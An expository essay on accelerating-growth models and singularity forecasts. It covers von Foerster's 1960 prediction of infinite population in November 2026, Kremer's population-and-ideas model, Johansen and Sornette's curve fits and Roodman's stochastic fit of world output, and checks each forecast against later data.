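# Rapid technological acceleration: how people and economies adjust, and what growth records say about singularity forecasts

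## Growth rates, doubling times and the meaning of a singularity

Economic growth is the yearly percentage increase in the goods and services that a society produces. For the world as a whole, economists use gross world product (GWP), the value of everything produced in a year. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings may have taken millennia, according to Roodman (2020) in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Yet growth in the United States, long among the richest economies, has hardly accelerated in modern times. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) puts it at roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

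This record raises two questions. Does growth accelerate without limit, so that some later generation will see a rate far beyond today's? And do people who live through fast change come to treat it as normal? The questions are connected because, if people can get used to almost any pace, neither a calm public nor a widespread feeling that everything is speeding up shows how fast output is growing.

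Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, at 10% in about 7 years, and at 30% in about 2.6 years. (Dividing 70 by the percentage gives a quick estimate, which is slightly too short at high rates.) Over 25 years, roughly a generation, output grows by a factor of 1.6 at 2%, 11 at 10% and about 700 at 30%. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use "explosive growth" to mean roughly 20 to 30% a year, around ten times the usual rate in a rich country today. A report from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, lists as one objection that 30% is very far outside the observed range.

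### From a growth rate to a date

When the yearly percentage stays the same, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. An exponential economy will pass any size one cares to name, given enough time, but there is no date at which it becomes infinite. Forecasts that end in a singularity usually start from a different assumption, namely that the percentage itself rises as the economy gets bigger. Roodman writes this as

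dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the economy (or of the population), t is time, and s is a constant that sets the overall pace. B is the scale exponent, which measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s · y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is s at any size, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

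For any positive B the equation has a solution that is easy to follow. The quantity y^(−B) shrinks as y grows, and under this equation it shrinks at a constant speed, sB. Starting from an initial size y₀, then,

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt, which is the same as y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

Anything that falls at a constant speed eventually hits zero, and y^(−B) can only be zero if y is infinite. This happens when t equals y₀^(−B)/(sB). Since s · y₀^B is the current growth rate, the expression reduces to a short formula:

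time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

If B = 1 and an economy starts out growing at 2% a year, the time left is 1/(1 × 0.02), or 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the one after that 6.25, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to exactly 50 years. The table compares this path with that of an economy that keeps growing at 2%.

| Years elapsed | Size at a constant 2% | Size if B = 1 | Growth rate if B = 1 |
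|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 2.5 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 100% |

Nearly all of the increase in the growth rate comes at the end. Growth takes half the time before the singularity to reach 4%, which would not look like a break in history. If annual figures were as noisy as real ones, an observer in year 25 would struggle to tell this path from a run of good years.

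The date also depends heavily on B. Roodman's preferred estimate for GWP since 10,000 BCE is 0.55, and with that value an economy growing at 2% has about 91 years left instead of 50. With B at 0.1, it would have 500 years left. Even so, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) notes that any positive power of size in the growth rate, however small, is enough to produce a singularity.

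Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic, but growth with a rising percentage rate is not always hyperbolic. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes cases that lie between exponential and hyperbolic growth. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of size, instead of with a power of it, the result is a double exponential, in which the percentage rises without bound but the quantity stays finite at every date. A quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after and so on is also superexponential (its growth rate keeps rising without bound), yet it never reaches infinity. Ord concludes that, without the assumption of a simple power law, no finite stretch of data can show whether a process will end in a singularity. Growth records can therefore show acceleration, but a forecast of infinite growth depends on the equation chosen to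 fit them.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, the singularity of a growth equation is the finite date at which its value becomes infinite, the fiftieth year in the example above. Futurists use the term "technological singularity" much more loosely, for a forecast period in which machine intelligence makes technical change too fast for people to predict or follow. In 1965, before the idea became popular, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better successor and leave human intelligence far behind.

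A forecast can include either kind of singularity without the other. The 1960 equation that predicted infinite population in November 2026 did not involve intelligent machines. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the technological singularity, thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord reports that Kurzweil therefore preferred the double exponential. The definition of a technological singularity does not require GWP growth to accelerate, although most people who forecast one expect it to.

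An infinite value can also be harmless, depending on what is measured. Ord gives the example of the average time a system runs between mistakes. That time goes to infinity as the system's success rate approaches 100%, but an infinite value would mean only that the system does a certain kind of task without errors.

Output is different because an economy cannot produce an infinite quantity of goods. The economist Robert Solow quipped that it is one thing to claim a quantity will eventually exceed any bound, and another to claim it will do so "before Christmas". People who work with these equations usually take the infinity to mean that the equation must have failed before that point. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that foreshadow a change of regime. By then, a factor that the modeller left out, and that was once too small to matter, has become important.

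Roodman suggests three candidates for the missing factor. The first is delay, because the equation treats innovation as a smooth flow that spreads everywhere at once, while real inventions arrive in steps and take time to adopt. Ord points out that if each round of improvement needs some minimum time, however short, growth can still be superexponential but cannot reach infinity. The second is behaviour, because the equation holds saving and investment to fixed rules even when circumstances have changed radically. The third is natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of them that production uses up, his simulated economy took off as before and then collapsed as the resources ran out.

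Defenders of accelerating-growth models can fairly answer the charge of absurdity by saying that a model can fail at infinity without failing soon. Exponential curves describe the early spread of many things that later level off, and nobody discards the curves for that reason. Ord argues that a hyperbola might likewise fit for a short time and yet cover a very large range of sizes. In the table above, the equation could break down when the economy has doubled or when it has grown fiftyfold. The infinity in year 50 does not help to decide between these, but evidence about delays, investment and resources might.

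### Why growth would depend on size

Most of these models rest on one feedback loop. More people and capital produce more ideas, and better ideas allow the economy to support more people and capital. Because one person's use of an idea does not prevent others from using it, a single discovery can raise output everywhere, so a larger economy improves its methods faster.

The simplest version comes from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people improve technology at twice the percentage rate. He also assumed, following Malthus, that population rises to the number the available technology can feed. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, which is the growth equation with B = 1.

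Roodman (2020) gives an example with more inputs in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input triples from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold to 36. If technology had stayed at its starting level, the same reinvestment rule would have doubled output each generation, which is exponential growth.

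The loop has largely broken on the population side. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth falls once incomes are high enough, because richer parents have fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. A forum post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, argues that if new ideas get harder to find, steady growth needs an exponentially growing population, and acceleration needs a population that grows faster as output rises. That would explain why growth has not sped up since 1880. On the same account, growth could accelerate later if higher output again leads to more researchers, for instance AI systems that do research.

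### Whose growth, and growth of what

A high growth rate means different things in different places. Frontier growth comes from inventing new methods, while catch-up growth comes from adopting methods already in use elsewhere and can be much faster, as it was in Japan. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use other countries' technology, not because it invented much itself.

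Catch-up growth ends once a country reaches the income of the leading economies. Suppose a country has one fifth of their income per person and grows at 10% a year while they grow at 2%. It will draw level in about 21 years, after which it has nothing left to copy and must invent at the same pace as everyone else. Ten percent growth in such a country is good evidence about how people live with rapid change, but poor evidence that the leading economies can grow that fast. GWP includes both kinds of growth, so it may speed up because poorer countries are closing the gap, even when the leading economies are growing no faster than before.

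The same growth record can also look quite different depending on whether the figures are for total output or output per person. Total output grows at roughly the sum of population growth and growth per person. For most of history nearly all of that growth came from population, since the great majority of people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800. Roodman gives average US growth per person since 1820 as 1.7% a year, while US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If growth per person had held at its average in both decades, total growth would have dropped from about 4.6% to about 2.4%, even though living standards were rising at the same rate. The familiar 2% trend line for the United States is for income per person, and Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes how well it describes the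 period since 1870, including the Depression and the Second World War.

Total output is usually the relevant quantity for the singularity equations, because the whole economy pays for new ideas. Income per person is more useful for studying whether people adjust, because it is closer to what they experience, but it is an average and can rise while many people's work disappears.

Ten cases offer evidence on the two questions. Several are dated forecasts or curves fitted to long records, which later data can contradict. Britain in the Industrial Revolution, the United States since 1870 and the fast-growing economies of East Asia show how people fared at very different rates of growth. The remaining cases come from the current dispute over AI, where the data cover only a few years and the conclusions depend more on models. The earliest forecast dates from 1960 and predicted an exact day.

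## The 1960 equation that put infinite population in November 2026

In November 1960, *Science* published *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which forecast that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The lead author, Heinz von Foerster, was an Austrian-born physicist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of systems that regulate themselves). He wrote the paper with two of his students at the University of Illinois. The paper forecasts population rather than output, but it uses the hyperbolic equation already described. The equation gives a population for every year, so later counts can test it long before 2026.

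### Coalitions against nature

Von Foerster and colleagues argued that human population growth could speed up as numbers rise, because people can communicate and form coalitions. A larger coalition might be better at fending off hazards and improving living conditions, and in the extreme case the whole species would act like a single player in a game against nature. Biologists had good reason to expect growth to slow instead. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so each extra fly lowers the growth rate a little and their number levels off along an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for creatures that can only compete. For humans, they cited the rise of cities and mass communication in support of their argument, but they had no measure of coalitions and tested the idea only against population totals.

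To do so, they let the growth rate (births minus deaths, per person) vary as a power of population and looked for the power that fitted best. Their data were 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards, after they had thrown out estimates that seemed to copy one another. The best-fitting curve was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the calendar year. The scale exponent B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, almost exactly the value in Kremer's later model. Growth on this curve is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve.

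The close fit made the authors confident about the date. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards, which put the first human being 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age astronomers then gave the universe. They treated this as a joke, but it was also early evidence that the formula could fail outside the period its data covered.

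### Friday the thirteenth

The value 2026.87 had an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, so the fit pointed to some time between 2021 and 2032. Any date from about 12 to 16 November 2026 rounds to 2026.87. Von Foerster and his co-authors chose Friday the 13th, which was also his birthday, as Yakovenko notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

It is hard to say how much of the rest was a joke. TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and wanted a striking way to show that accelerating growth leads to trouble. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern describes him as a trained magician who never broke character in public. Von Foerster's archive shows that the authors first wrote that humanity would "choke" to death, then changed the word to "squeezed".

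Since nobody wanted shorter lives, they proposed lowering the birth rate. They calculated that cutting it by about half, to slightly more than two children per family, would hold the population steady. They called the control mechanism a "peoplo-stat", after the thermostat, and listed methods already being discussed, including heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

Mathematicians and demographers objected in letters to *Science* in 1961. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" from those letters. One objection was that the equation ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply, and arithmetic supports this. The equation has the population growing 26% a year by the start of 2023. Women of child-bearing age make up roughly a quarter of the world's population, so even if they all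 had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would not grow that fast.

Von Foerster and his coauthors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. According to MacEachern, von Foerster had to rewrite one scathing rebuttal at the last minute when he learned that the letter he was answering was a joke. In 1962 he and his coauthors published a further reply, which Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population*, under a title that contrasted "projections" with "forecasts". A projection is only a calculation of what follows if a trend continues, and the original paper included that condition under its title. This is a fair answer to anyone who took the infinity literally, but it is less convincing as an account of the whole paper, because they also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years and that technology would keep pace with population for at least three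 more generations.

### Ahead of schedule until the 1990s

The equation can be checked against actual population in the years before 2026. It gives 5.0 billion for 1990, a total the world had already reached in 1987, and 6.9 billion for 2000, which the world reached only around 2010. Its later estimates are absurdly high, at 27 billion for 2020 and 96 billion for 2025, when the actual population was still close to 8 billion.

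The table compares the curve with actual population. The 1971 figure comes from *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018), and the 2023 figure is a World Bank estimate taken from Yakovenko. The others are United Nations (UN) figures. Dotyk's *Slavný vědec před 60 lety stanovil konec lidstva na rok 2026* gives the years when, according to the UN, population reached each of the most recent billions, and Elbalad News' *الإحصاء يعلن وصول سكان مصر لـ 108.6 مليون نسمة* (2026) gives the figures for 1987 and 2026. The curve values are for 1 January, except in the last row.

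| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.8% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 1998 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 3.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 26% |
| July 2026 | 480 | 8.3 | 270% |

Population was thus ahead of the curve in 1987, more than two decades after its percentage growth had peaked. This is possible because a population's size depends on all its past growth, not just its current rate. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026) that world growth peaked at a little over 2% in the early 1960s. The curve then required only about 1.5%. Older estimates put the peak in 1968, when the curve still required only 1.7%. Population pulled ahead, and by 1971 it was about 11% above the curve. The lead then shrank because the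 actual growth rate was falling while the rate the curve required kept rising, passing 2% in 1977. The lead did not disappear until the early 1990s.

*Science* published two follow-ups, in 1975 and 1987. In the title of the first, James Serrin asked whether doomsday was on target. The curve gives 3.6 billion for 1975, a number the world had passed by 1971. In the title of the second, Umpleby reported that population was still ahead of schedule, and it was, by two or three years. According to SciTechDaily, the equation also beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s. A reader who compared population totals had good reason to take the equation more seriously in 1987 than in 1960, although the growth rate had been inconsistent with it for a decade.

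This also explains why authors disagree about when the equation failed. SciTechDaily says population fell behind the curve around 1993, while Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds it still ahead at the halfway point in 1994. Both compare population totals with the original curve, and the data aren't accurate enough for a one-year difference to matter. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence from the late 1970s, about when actual growth fell below the rate on the curve. *Hominid evolution* (2010) found no clear departure, but only after moving the singularity to about 2040. That later curve gives about 17 billion people for 2026, twice the real number.

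By November 2026, the forecast had become a curiosity. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?' Why a 1960 Scientist's Population Prediction Is Going Viral Again* (2026) explained why population had diverged from the forecast. The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna had planned a "doomsday conference" for the predicted day. World population was about 8.3 billion and growing at 0.83% a year.

### How the demographic transition broke the loop

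The equation works only if better living conditions make the population grow faster. For most of history they did, because extra food kept more children alive. But in the demographic transition, death rates fall first, and birth rates then fall as incomes rise and parents come to expect their children to survive.

Round numbers illustrate why this first looked like endless acceleration. Suppose a society has 40 births and 38 deaths per thousand people each year, and so grows by 0.2%. If medicine and nutrition cut deaths to 20, growth rises to 2% even though the birth rate hasn't changed. Cutting deaths to 10 would raise growth to 3%, but deaths can't fall much further after that. If births then drop to 18, growth falls to 0.8%, near today's rate.

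The demographer Dean Spears, also quoted in Último Segundo, says the model's main fault is that von Foerster and his co-authors misread the cause of the population boom. He says the boom came from falling mortality, especially among children, and could not continue once most children survived. In the same article, Cohen remarks that von Foerster's analysis was right just when it stopped being valid.

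Since then the link has reversed. In the UN figures for 2026, women have an average of 1.47 children in more developed countries and 2.34 in less developed ones. The average is 0.76 in South Korea and 5.84 in Chad. The decline does not seem to depend on any one culture or government. Kenji Itao examined 200 years of records from 237 countries and territories and found that fertility followed common mathematical patterns as it fell with development, according to RIKEN's *Universal patterns govern global fertility decline* (2026).

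The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, so in a sense the world took the authors' advice. Population is still growing because death rates have also fallen and many countries have young populations. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, observes that nobody had to install a peoplo-stat because people evidently had one built in, since surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children. Von Foerster and colleagues had credited humanity with a unique capacity to organise itself, but their equation did not allow for millions of couples separately deciding to have fewer children.

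### A singularity "cancelled" around 1960

In 2019 the essayist Scott Alexander argued that as long as richer societies had more people, and therefore more inventors, output and population accelerated together, and the time the world economy took to double kept shrinking. He plotted these doubling times and found that for most of history their trend led to a singularity in the early 21st century. Around 1960 they stopped falling. In his view the demographic transition had "cancelled" the singularity, because more wealth no longer produced more inventors. He thought only a substitute for people, such as machines, could restart the acceleration.

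Readers objected to how Alexander had drawn the graph, which measured time in years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale. On a hyperbola, the doubling time is proportional to the time left before the singularity, so a graph that counts back from 2020 assumes a singularity in that year. One reader changed the reference year to 2050 or 2100 and found that the recent points bunched together and lay much closer to the old line. Alexander replied with a graph of growth against the size of the economy, which uses no dates and shows the same slowdown. This seems enough to show that growth stopped accelerating, but it does not establish exactly when.

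The choice of 1960 is the weakest part of the argument. It fits the peak in the population growth rate, but total population stayed ahead of the 1960 curve for three more decades. In the United States, where many of the new methods came from, income per person had been growing at a steady rate since long before 1960. Alexander acknowledges that population levelled off in the most advanced countries before it did worldwide, and that more researchers were meanwhile pursuing ideas that had become harder to find. These complications weaken his date more than his proposed mechanism, which requires only that the supply of inventors stop growing ever faster.

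### Five doublings of evidence

The two-thousand-year record provides less evidence for the equation than its length suggests, because population doubles fewer than five times along the fitted curve, from about 95 million in the first year to 2.7 billion in 1958. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" says that reaching doomsday meant extrapolating only 4% beyond the last observation. That is about right in calendar years, but the curve contains another five doublings between 1960 and 2025, as many as in the entire record, and each would have had to come faster than the one before.

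The data supported the claim that percentage growth had risen over the long run, and for a while they allowed good short-range forecasts. Ediev thinks the fit may even reflect a real feedback in which larger populations produce more knowledge and so survive better. But the data were not enough to fix the date. The stated error of 5.5 years assumed that the equation was right and that only the estimates were noisy. Johansen and Sornette, using data up to 2000, tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and according to Yakovenko, the exponents they found (0.88, 1.01 and 1.14) were all close enough to 1 to suit a simple hyperbola. The physics blog Mokslas plus, in *End of the world in 2026?*, gets a reasonable fit with doomsday around 2100.

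Nor is it clear that one curve describes the whole period. Yakovenko finds hyperbolic growth of this kind only from about 1700 to 2000, after a much slower regime, and links the change to fossil fuels. Even that fit is loose at the end, since before he adds a correction his curve gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, over a third too many. With the correction he predicts that population will peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion. The UN's count had already passed this by mid-2026, and the UN expects 9.7 billion in 2050. (Yakovenko cautions that his fit applies to the World Bank's slightly lower series.)

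The economist Javier Birchenall parodied the method in *Science* in 2026 by applying Japan's current rate of population decline to the whole world, which left it empty on 5 May 3108. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, he objects that von Foerster treated a temporary demographic pattern as a permanent law. In 1960, families in the richest countries were already smaller than those in the poorest, a warning that the pattern might not last, but the 24 population totals did not show this.

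## Fitting one accelerating curve to twelve thousand years of world output

Von Foerster and his co-authors only sketched why larger populations should grow faster. In 1993, Kremer derived almost the same equation from ordinary economic assumptions, which let researchers test the idea on more than population totals. Later authors extended the approach from population to output. Roodman, the most careful of them, found that the best-fitting curve reaches infinity around 2047.

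### More people, more ideas, more food

Suppose that the amount of land is fixed, and that output Y depends on technology A and population p:

Y = A · p^α

The exponent α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore A · p^(α−1), which falls as numbers rise. Kremer's Malthusian assumption means that the population grows until income per person has dropped to the level ȳ at which births and deaths balance. This gives

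p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two thirds, the outer exponent is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

His other assumption, an equal chance of inventing for everyone, means that technology grows at the rate g · p, where g is research productivity per person. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology,

growth rate of population = g · p/(1−α)

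Kremer compared this prediction with 37 growth rates for world population from one million BCE to 1990. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people (standard error 0.03), whereas it should have been unrelated to population size if population had no effect on invention. The fitted line also passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model predicts.

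The line accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, but this figure depends heavily on the most recent decades. It fell to 62% when Kremer gave longer intervals more weight, although the slope hardly changed. In the older data, the pattern is clearest over very long periods. Growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Over a century or two, the Black Death or the Mongol conquests could hide the pattern completely. Random errors in the ancient figures should also have hidden it, since an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too high.

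The idea that technology drives its own growth, regardless of the number of people, fits the postwar record poorly. Kremer calculated that for this idea to reproduce the population record, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with roughly the cube of its level. Technology about doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not rise by anything close to that.

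Kremer's own line no longer fits the data either. At today's 8.3 billion people, it predicts population growth of 4.3% a year, about five times the actual rate. Kremer expected such a break because of the demographic transition, but his simple equation can't predict when it would come.

### What rising seas did to Tasmania

When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. Kremer treated this as a natural experiment. If the separated regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people and so should have made faster technological progress. By 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the larger a region was, the more advanced its technology should have been.

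The five regions ranked in the expected order. The Old World was the most technologically advanced, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania lacked mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The chance of five regions falling into this order at random is 1 in 120.

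The last column of the table gives the densities that Kremer calculated from the model after choosing research productivity to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Density in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
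| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The ranking supports the model better than the numbers do. The model puts the density of the Americas at less than a sixth of the estimate. Matching the Old World would also require population to affect growth more than six times as strongly as it does in the regression. With an effect that strong, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite in about 1573. Kremer suggests possible reasons for the mismatch, including differences in land quality and an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BCE.

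Even the ranking has another possible explanation. A larger land mass is likely to have more kinds of plants and animals worth domesticating, which would help its inhabitants regardless of their number. With only five regions, it is hard to separate this effect from that of population.

### A critical date of 2052

Johansen and Sornette took a physicist's approach and focused more on the date of the singularity than on the mechanism behind it. They fitted accelerating curves to world population since the year 0, to estimates of world output, and to stock market indices, including a version of the Dow Jones index going back to 1790. When they fitted the simplest curve without fixing the singularity date in advance, they got 2078 for population and 2067 or 2068 for the two American stock indices.

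The data wobbled around these curves, so the researchers added a wave whose cycles get shorter as the singularity approaches. The best fit for population then put the singularity at 2056. They repeated the fit after dropping a few points from either end of the record, and settled on 2052, plus or minus 10 years. Fitting the same type of wave to the Dow Jones index gave a singularity date of 2053.

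Part of the agreement comes from how they selected the fits. A second fit to the population data, with a slightly different wave, put the singularity in 2079. They discarded most of the Dow Jones fits, leaving five, because the waves lacked the properties they expected from their earlier work on stock market crashes. Fitting the population record only up to 1970 gave results clearly different from the rest.

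Johansen and Sornette illustrated their idea of a change of regime with a coin spinning on a table. In the ideal equations, the coin turns faster and faster and makes infinitely many rotations in a finite time, but friction stops a real coin shortly before then. On this reading, the slowdown in population growth after 1970 corresponds to the friction, and it meant that humanity had already entered the transition to a new regime. The slowdown began about eighty years before the critical date, which is close relative to the period they studied, only about 4% of its length. The new regime might be an ecological collapse, a society that values knowledge above material wealth, or the settlement of other planets followed by another round of acceleration.

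That is a reasonable way to treat an infinity in an equation, but it makes the forecast hard to test. Continued acceleration would have confirmed the approach to 2052, and they counted the slowdown as confirmation too.

### Why Roodman added chance

Forecasters often distinguish an inside view, based on the details of a case, from an outside view, based on how similar cases have turned out. Roodman thought a sensible inside view was that world growth would settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up. He wanted to compare this with an outside view drawn from the longest record available.

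Earlier authors had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated the distance of each data point from it as an error. This makes the errors harmless, since history always returns to the same curve. But if growth depends on size, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and the delay can last for centuries. An invention that comes early has the opposite effect. Roodman therefore put a random shock into the growth equation at every instant:

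dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term in the bracket is the hyperbolic growth equation. When δ is negative, the second term represents steady depreciation, as knowledge is lost and equipment wears out. dW represents random shocks that average zero, and σ controls their size. The method also works with unevenly spaced data, which matters here because the first two data points are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine.

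The square root is there for convenience. With shocks of exactly this form, the quantity Y^(−B), which falls steadily to zero in the plain equation, follows a random process that financial economists already knew how to solve. Roodman acknowledges that this choice ties the size of the shocks to the speed of growth, so the equation may overstate or understate how random history has been.

In Roodman's simulations, the same starting point leads to very different histories. Of twenty runs that begin in 10,000 BCE, one explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not done so by 5000 CE. He hoped that the shocks would also make infinite output possible rather than inevitable.

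### The record since 10,000 BCE

The GWP series, in 1990 dollars, starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. This is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence. The series reaches $78 billion in the year 1, $274 billion in 1500, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. World output doubled about fifteen times, but nearly four of those doublings came after 1950. The population record of 1960 has fewer than five doublings.

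Much of the early series is population under another name. For most dates before 1500, Roodman had no direct estimate of income and assumed that it rose and fell with population. As a result, income per person in his series drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, while historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became better off. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones, and he checked what would happen if they were all much too high or much too low. The explosion moved by only three or four years. (Whether the early data show a smooth rise or a few separate jumps is a different dispute.)

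Roodman's preferred estimate of the scale exponent B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Half of the simulated futures that start from 2019 have exploded by 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. The paper is dated June 2020, and its appearance on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026 did not bring the projection up to date. The date depends on which data go in:

| Data used | Scale exponent B | Median explosion year |
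|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |

He starts in 10,000 BCE because one equation may not fit the periods before and after language changed how ideas spread, which happened tens of thousands of years earlier. He prefers data at ten-year intervals because yearly figures include short-lived booms and slumps, which can make the long-run acceleration look weaker. These are fair reasons, but the choice of ten-year intervals alone brings the projected explosion forward by 26 years.

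Even with shocks in the model, the probability that output never explodes to infinity, starting from 2019, is about 10^−69. It is so small because depreciation outweighs growth in the fitted equation only when world output is below about $69 million, enough to keep some 170,000 people at subsistence. Output would have to shrink about a millionfold to fall that low, and the model's shocks are far too mild for that. The calculation assumes that the equation is right and will stay right, so the result is very weak evidence about whether real growth will explode.

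Fitted to the full million years, the same equation implies, strangely, that early humans had a 98% chance of never reaching an explosion. Roodman suggests that either our ancestors were extremely lucky, and only the descendants of the lucky are here to study the question, or the model leaves out something important, which he says it surely does.

### Sixty years or twenty-eight?

The time left until the singularity is 1/(B × growth rate). In 2019 the world economy grew by about 3%. With B at 0.55, the time left is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 60 years, which puts the singularity around 2080. The 2047 date, 28 years after 2019, would require a 2019 growth rate of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%.

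This rough arithmetic ignores shocks and depreciation, but putting 2019 output into Roodman's fitted equation gives a similar answer of about 7% growth a year. His model calculates growth from the size of the economy and does not use the world's actual growth rate, which was less than half that.

The gap has not always been in this direction. The table compares the growth rate that the fitted equation gives at the start of each period with actual growth, based on the paper's GWP series.

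| Period | Yearly growth in the equation | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

From the late nineteenth century until the 1970s, world output grew much faster than the equation implies. Since then it has grown more slowly than the equation implies, and the shortfall has widened because the equation's growth rate keeps rising. Output stayed close to the curve for decades after its growth rate had stopped following it, as population did with the 1960 curve.

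Roodman found the same problem with a more formal test. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated the path to that date, and checked where actual output ranked among the simulated results. If the model were right, these rankings should have been spread evenly. Instead, 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four data points since 1990 were all low. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than expected from the earlier record.

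The forecast date has also moved later. When Roodman used data only through 2000, the median forecast for the explosion was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047, so the time left shrank only from 31 years to 28. With an older set of output estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong, also ending in 2000, the forecast was 2022.

This doesn't rule out a later return to acceleration, but it counts against using 2047 as a forecast. Even the date of around 2080 assumes that growth will again start to rise as the world economy gets larger.

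### Is steady growth the real puzzle?

Roodman thinks the steady growth of the last two centuries may be the anomaly. In the standard model of economic growth, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, growth is constant because the model assumes that population and technology grow at constant rates. If every input responds to output instead, growth almost always speeds up or dies away. Acceleration is therefore easier to explain than a constant rate, which needs a special reason. Population growth is the natural candidate, but its long decline in the United States did not slow the growth of income per person.

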